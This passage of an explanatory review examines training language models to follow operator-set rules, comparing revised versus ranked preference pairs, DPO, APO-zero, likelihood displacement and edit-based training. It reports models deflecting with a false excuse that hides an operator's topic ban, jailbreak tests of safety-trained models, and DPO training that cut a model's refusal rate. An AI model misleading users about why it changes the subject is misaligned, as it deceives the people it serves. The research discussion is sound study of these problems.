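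Bell and colleagues report that, across all five models, win rates over system prompting were 82.5% to 94.7% on principles the models had not seen in training. Win rates over prompted critique and revision were 66.8% to 86.9%. They also trained an Olmo-3-7B model with constitutional AI. The Olmo model trained with their own method beat it in 77.1% of comparisons, even when the constitutional AI model had the new principles in its prompt. The gains varied more in unfamiliar fields. In finance, the win rate over system prompting ranged from 51.5%, barely better than chance, to 82.4%.

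Claude Opus 4.8 judged these comparisons, and 162 people checked a sample of them. A majority of the people preferred the trained model's answer in 85.3% of cases, while the judge preferred it in 91.3%, so the judge may somewhat overrate the trained model's answers. The human preference results also come only from Tulu, the model with the highest win rates on unseen principles. The trained models' final answers were about twice as long as those from prompted critique and revision, and judges often favour longer answers. However, the win rates over that method held up when Bell and colleagues counted only cases in which the trained model's answer was shorter.

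These results are stronger evidence than DPF's that training can teach a model to follow rules it has never seen. Win rates only compare how well answers follow the principles, so a winning answer may still break them. Bell and colleagues also counted violations, and all five trained models had fewer than their system-prompted originals. But most of their principles concern general tone and content, and they did not test bans on particular topics, so the results don't show how their models would do on the Pink Elephant Problem.

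### Who should set the limits?

Castricato and colleagues argue that their approach lets businesses and users who adopt a model make their own moderation choices, for example to suit their cultural context. They suggest that deployers might eventually adjust a model's safety behaviour in the same way.

They also concede that their method can make censorship more effective. Their training pairs include climate denial and climate science, and a model that can avoid climate denial on instruction could presumably learn to avoid climate science too. They believe the benefit of giving more people a say outweighs this risk, but they offer no evidence for this. In their favour, censors can already block words or filter answers, so DPF only gives them a smoother way to censor.

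These smooth replies can mislead the user, however. One that Castricato and colleagues describe as graceful begins, "I am sorry, but I am not an expert in photography." This gives the user a false reason for the change of subject and no sign that someone has forbidden the topic. The university adviser, by contrast, says openly that it cannot discuss American universities. The operator controls the model's behavior through the system prompt, which the user may never see. Castricato and colleagues describe both operators and users as gaining more choice, but the two groups' interests can conflict.

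Later work by Bell and colleagues addresses part of this concern. When their trained models refused a request, they gave an explanation based on their principles 91.4% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the original models with a system prompt. The researchers also gave their models deliberately harmful principles, and the models complied with harmful requests in no more than 0.4% of cases. This is reassuring about operators who want dangerous help, but a censor's instructions don't have to look harmful, and these methods train models to obey rules like "Discuss something else".

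## Is a revised answer a better training signal than a ranked one?

Castricato and colleagues preferred revision to ranking because it let them control how the two answers differ. But they did not train a model on ranked pairs, or one by supervised learning on the revisions alone, so the fall in mentions could come from revision, from DPO, or simply from training on many relevant conversations.

There are reasonable arguments for both revised and ranked answers. If the rule is to avoid discussing Nike, and a judge picks a long reply about Adidas's prices over a short, friendly one about Nike, training on that pair also favours long replies about prices. Some of these unintended preferences average out over thousands of pairs, but a judge's consistent preference for length does not. A revised answer stays closer to the original than a second, separate answer would, so more of the training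 signal concerns the rule.

On the other hand, two answers sampled from the same model share its habits. If the model often ends answers with an emoji, the emoji appears in both preferred and rejected answers, and its effect on training mostly cancels out. A reviser's habits appear only in the preferred answer, so every pair reinforces them. Ranked answers can also come from the model being trained, so that training acts on sentences it would write itself.

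### The closest comparison

Six months after the DPF paper, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) compared revised and ranked pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 general prompts. For the revised pairs, which they call CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), Llama answered each prompt and GPT-4-turbo improved the answer with as few changes as possible. For one set of ranked pairs, Llama answered each prompt twice and GPT-4-turbo chose the better answer. Another ranked set used existing answers from other models, most of them weaker than Llama. In the fourth dataset, a control, GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers from scratch, so they had the stronger model's quality but did not closely match Llama's answers.

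The researchers trained on each dataset with five objectives, including supervised training on the preferred answers, DPO, and a new objective called APO-zero. They then tested the models on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, using its June and August 2024 versions. Llama started at 41.45% and 40.5%. These are the largest gains in percentage points over 18 passes through the data, with June before August:

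| Pairs | Supervised | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| Two of Llama's answers, ranked | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |
| Other models' answers, ranked | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | 0.80 / 4.65 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's own | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 |

Whether revised answers are a better training signal than ranked ones depends on the loss. With plain DPO, the objective that DPF uses, revised pairs did clearly worse than pairs ranked from Llama's own answers on the June questions and about as well on the August ones. With APO-zero, revised pairs gave the best result in the study on both.

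The figures are inexact because each comes from the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by its score on the test itself, and a single score on the 988-question June version has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Averages over all the checkpoints are a fairer guide. Under APO-zero, revised pairs averaged gains of 2.93 and 4.39 points, against 0.02 and 2.19 for Llama's ranked answers, so their advantage there does not come from checkpoint selection. Under DPO, revised pairs averaged changes of −1.68 and 2.77 points, against 0.56 and 2.71 for the ranked answers. The June figures for supervised training are identical for revised and ranked answers, down to the standard deviation, which suggests a copying error in one of them.

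The control is good evidence for revision, because its preferred answers also came from GPT-4-turbo, yet DPO on those pairs made Llama worse. But the revised pairs were only a little more alike than the ranked ones. The two answers in a revised pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, against 39% for two answers sampled from Llama. Much of the advantage over ranking may therefore come from GPT-4-turbo's corrections. It could correct Llama's factual errors when revising, but could only choose between Llama's answers when judging. About 4 of the 7.65 points came from the test's 267 trivia questions.

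D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' result is hard to apply to DPF because they asked for answers that were clearer, more correct and more engaging, a broad aim with many ways to improve. The Pink Elephant Problem concerns only whether a reply names one topic. A judge can easily see that in any two answers, so ranking might be at less of a disadvantage there. Even for general quality, the result varied with the test. On AlpacaEval, where a model judges open-ended answers, the best training on Llama's ranked answers gained 7.63 points, while the best on revised pairs gained 5.08.

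### How the preferred answer can become less likely

The DPO loss can be the same whether the revised reply becomes more likely or less likely. In the earlier running-shoe example, training raised the log-probability of the Adidas revision from −42 to −41 and lowered that of the Nike original from −30 to −36. Suppose the revision had instead fallen to −45 and the original to −40. The margin would still be 0.5 × (−3 − (−10)) = 3.5, so the loss would be the same, even though the reply the developer wants would be about 20 times less likely than before training.

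APO-zero measures each answer against its own starting point. Write r_w for β times the change in the revision's log-probability since the start of training, and r_l for the same quantity for the original. Then

APO-zero loss = σ(r_l) − σ(r_w).

To lower this loss fully, training has to raise the revision above its probability under the reference model and push the original below. That reference probability is the "anchor" in the name Anchored Preference Optimization (APO). With β = 0.5, the loss separates the two outcomes that DPO cannot tell apart:

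| | Revision | Original | DPO loss | APO-zero loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −30 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Revision rises | −41 | −36 | 0.03 | −0.58 |
| Revision falls | −45 | −40 | 0.03 | −0.18 |

A related objective, APO-down, is designed to lower the probability of both answers, and to lower that of the dispreferred one more. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the preferred ones in its data. Training on the revised pairs with APO-down left Llama worse than before at every checkpoint, as one would expect when training makes good answers less probable. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that on held-out pairs, DPO changed the probabilities first as APO-zero does and later as APO-down does. They also found that Llama's original answers stayed more probable than the revisions after training, as the Nike reply does in the example.

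When both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and studied where the probability goes. The shift is harmless if the probability goes to a different sentence recommending Adidas, but it works against the purpose of the training if it goes to a different sentence recommending Nike.

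The harmful kind occurs even in simple cases. Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt with one-word answers, training it to prefer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. They attribute this to the vectors the model has for each word. The update favours words whose vectors point along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words have in common cancels in that difference, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

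For longer answers, Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. At each token of an answer, the model computes a vector that represents the text so far. The score adds up these vectors for each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. When they trained models on groups of 512 pairs, the preferred answers gained probability in groups with low scores and lost more probability as the group's score rose. The number of edits separating the two answers did not predict the losses.

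In one experiment, they used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse more unsafe requests. The model answered each request twice, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the winner. Training on these pairs instead cut the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised refusals more.

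Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved that the DPO loss does not rule out such outcomes. They considered an idealised model with a separate adjustable parameter for every answer, trained on pairs that share no answers. Such a model reaches the lowest possible loss once it gives the dispreferred answers zero probability and the preferred ones any probability above zero. Nearly all the probability can therefore end up on text that is not in the data. A larger β can slow the approach to the lowest loss but does not change which solutions reach it.

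Fisch and colleagues also analysed a model that ignores word order. In that model, the preferred answer loses probability faster when the two answers are similar, and the texts that gain probability consist entirely of a word that sets the preferred answer apart, such as "Adidas" repeated over and over. Real language models use context, and their training stops long before the limit, so the proofs show a weakness in the objective but don't predict how far any given model will shift probability this way.

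### Does this happen to DPF?

DPF's pairs seem prone to displacement because both replies continue the same conversation in a sentence or two, and a good revision keeps most of the wording. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, gives small differences between answers as a reason for using DPO-Positive instead of plain DPO. DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

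But Razin and colleagues traced the danger to high CHES scores, not to similar wording. Pairs of two refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. A DPF pair is more like the second kind, with one answer that breaks the rule and one that obeys it, because DPF's filters discard pairs in which both replies name the Pink Elephant or neither does. The pairs that damaged Llama's refusals were ranked ones. When a model usually behaves the same way, ranking produces two answers of the same type, and revision avoids this if the reviser corrects the violation.

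The trained DPF models also mentioned the Pink Elephant about half as often as before and kept their general abilities, so they did not show a reversal like Llama's. A milder displacement could still explain some of the remaining failures. Displacement is a known risk of the loss Castricato and colleagues used, but they did not report how the probabilities of the revisions changed during training, so it has not been demonstrated in their models.

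### What DPO adds to supervised training

A developer who has good revisions could simply train a model to imitate them. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (1 February 2024), published a few days before the DPF paper, allows a small comparison of this method with DPF's. The team asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to answer prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then to criticise and revise its answers under Anthropic's principles. They used half of the data for supervised fine-tuning of a Mistral 7B base model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They turned the other half into DPO pairs in which the revision was preferred to the original, as in DPF.

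They tested the models on ten harmful requests, with and without a safety instruction and a jailbreak (a prompt designed to talk a model out of its rules). The scores count the requests that each model handled safely:

| Training | No added prompt | Safety instruction | Jailbreak | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on revisions, then DPO | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Supervised on revisions only | 10 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
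| Baseline without revision data | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

DPO changed no score. Supervised training had already reached ten out of ten in the first two columns, so only the jailbreak score could have improved, and it had plenty of room to. Ten requests are too few to rule out a useful effect. The result does show that supervised training on revisions can improve a model a great deal by itself, which makes its absence from the DPF experiment a more serious gap.

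Other evidence is mixed. Bell and colleagues found that supervised training on revisions helped far more than DPO on the pairs, though the supervised training used a much higher learning rate. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' August test, supervised training on the revisions gained 2.70 points and DPO gained 5.05. Supervised training may do best where the model needs to learn a new kind of answer, such as a refusal, while training on comparisons may do best where the model already writes passable answers and needs to drop particular faults. Learning to avoid a named topic involves some of each.

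### When revisions carry their own faults

Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, used revisions in eight languages to train a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, first by supervised learning and then by DPO on pairs of original and revised answers. A baseline trained without revisions gave harmful answers to 31% of 600 test prompts, compared with 25% for the model trained on revisions that followed a critique and 14% for the model trained on revisions written without one. Bai and colleagues, however, had found that critiques helped models of about this size. Bevan suspects that the training data explains the difference, because revisions often began with remarks such as "Sure, here's the revised response", and did so more often after a critique. Example revisions in the prompt and automatic filters removed only some of these remarks.

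If a revised answer contains a remark that it is a revision, DPO can lower its loss by making such remarks more likely, because the original answer never contains them. With ranked answers, this difference would mostly cancel out. DPF's filters check only for the Pink Elephant, so they would not remove these remarks.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, found a worse case when repeating constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, but the final model sometimes repeated closing pleasantries over and over. Zhang traced the fault to repeated emojis in the revisions used for supervised training. For the DPO pairs, the model answered each prompt twice, without revision, and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. The collapse is therefore not evidence against DPO on revised pairs, but it shows how readily a small model can pick up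 a defect from the revisions it imitates.

Zhang tried a remedy in a 2026 Stanford course project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to remove loops, emojis and broken endings from the revisions, and later from the sampled answers before GPT-4o ranked them, with instructions to keep every refusal a refusal. Training then ran smoothly, with the loss falling and the margin between preferred and dispreferred answers growing. Zhang takes this as a sign that the collapse has gone, but had not yet tested the finished model for repetition, safety or helpfulness. Smooth training curves are weak evidence, because a model can learn to tell preferred answers from dispreferred ones and still write badly when it generates its own.

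Another way to keep a reviser's style out of the data is to not use a reviser. For safety training, the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals its own model produced when a system prompt told it to refuse. It used the model's refusals as the preferred answers and the model's ordinary replies as the dispreferred ones. For open-ended writing, where no simple rule defines a good answer, the report kept to sampling and scoring.

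### Training on the edit alone

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use much smaller revisions in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*. Their models had to follow instructions about how to reason before answering, such as using only capital letters or a particular language. An editor (a script or GPT-5) finds the first place where the model's reasoning breaks the instruction and replaces only enough text to fix it, on average fewer than two tokens. The model then continues from there until the next violation, which the editor fixes in the same way. In the running-shoe reply, the editor would change "Nike" to "Adidas" and the chatbot would finish the sentence.

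Training raises the probability of the edited tokens only, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss of supervised learning. A second term keeps the model close to its original predictions on the text it wrote between edits. This avoids DPO's habit of adjusting every later word in both answers, and the preferred text is mostly the model's own. The researchers compared versions of Qwen3-32B on instructions of the kinds used in training, on new kinds of instruction, and on olympiad mathematics with no such instruction:

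| Training | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Supervised on the whole edited text | 40.3% | 5% | 61% |
| Supervised on GPT-5's answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO, rewarding compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits only, fixed data | 87% | 68.4% | 57% |
| Edits only, refreshed during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The second and fifth rows use the same texts, so the rise in compliance from 40.3% to 87% comes from how the model was trained on them. Concentrating on the edits accounts for nearly all of that rise, since compliance was still 85% without the second term. On new instructions, however, dropping that term cut compliance from 68.4% to 30%, so concentrating on the edits does not by itself explain how well the skill transferred.

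The comparison with GRPO, which scores whole answers, is closer to DPF's situation than the CLAIR experiment is, because the aim was to obey an instruction in the prompt. Correction did better than GRPO. For example, the untrained model never reasoned in JSON, a structured data format, when told to, so GRPO had no successes to reinforce and compliance stayed at 0%. Training on fixed edits raised it to 75%. Ranking would have the same problem wherever every sampled answer breaks the rule. This would be less common for the Pink Elephant Problem, since even the untrained OpenHermes models avoided the unwanted topic in about two thirds of conversations.

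Yakovleva and colleagues also give a DPO version of their loss, with the edited words preferred to the words they replaced. It would push the model away from the mistake as well as towards the correction, as DPF does with whole replies. They leave comparing the two losses to future work.
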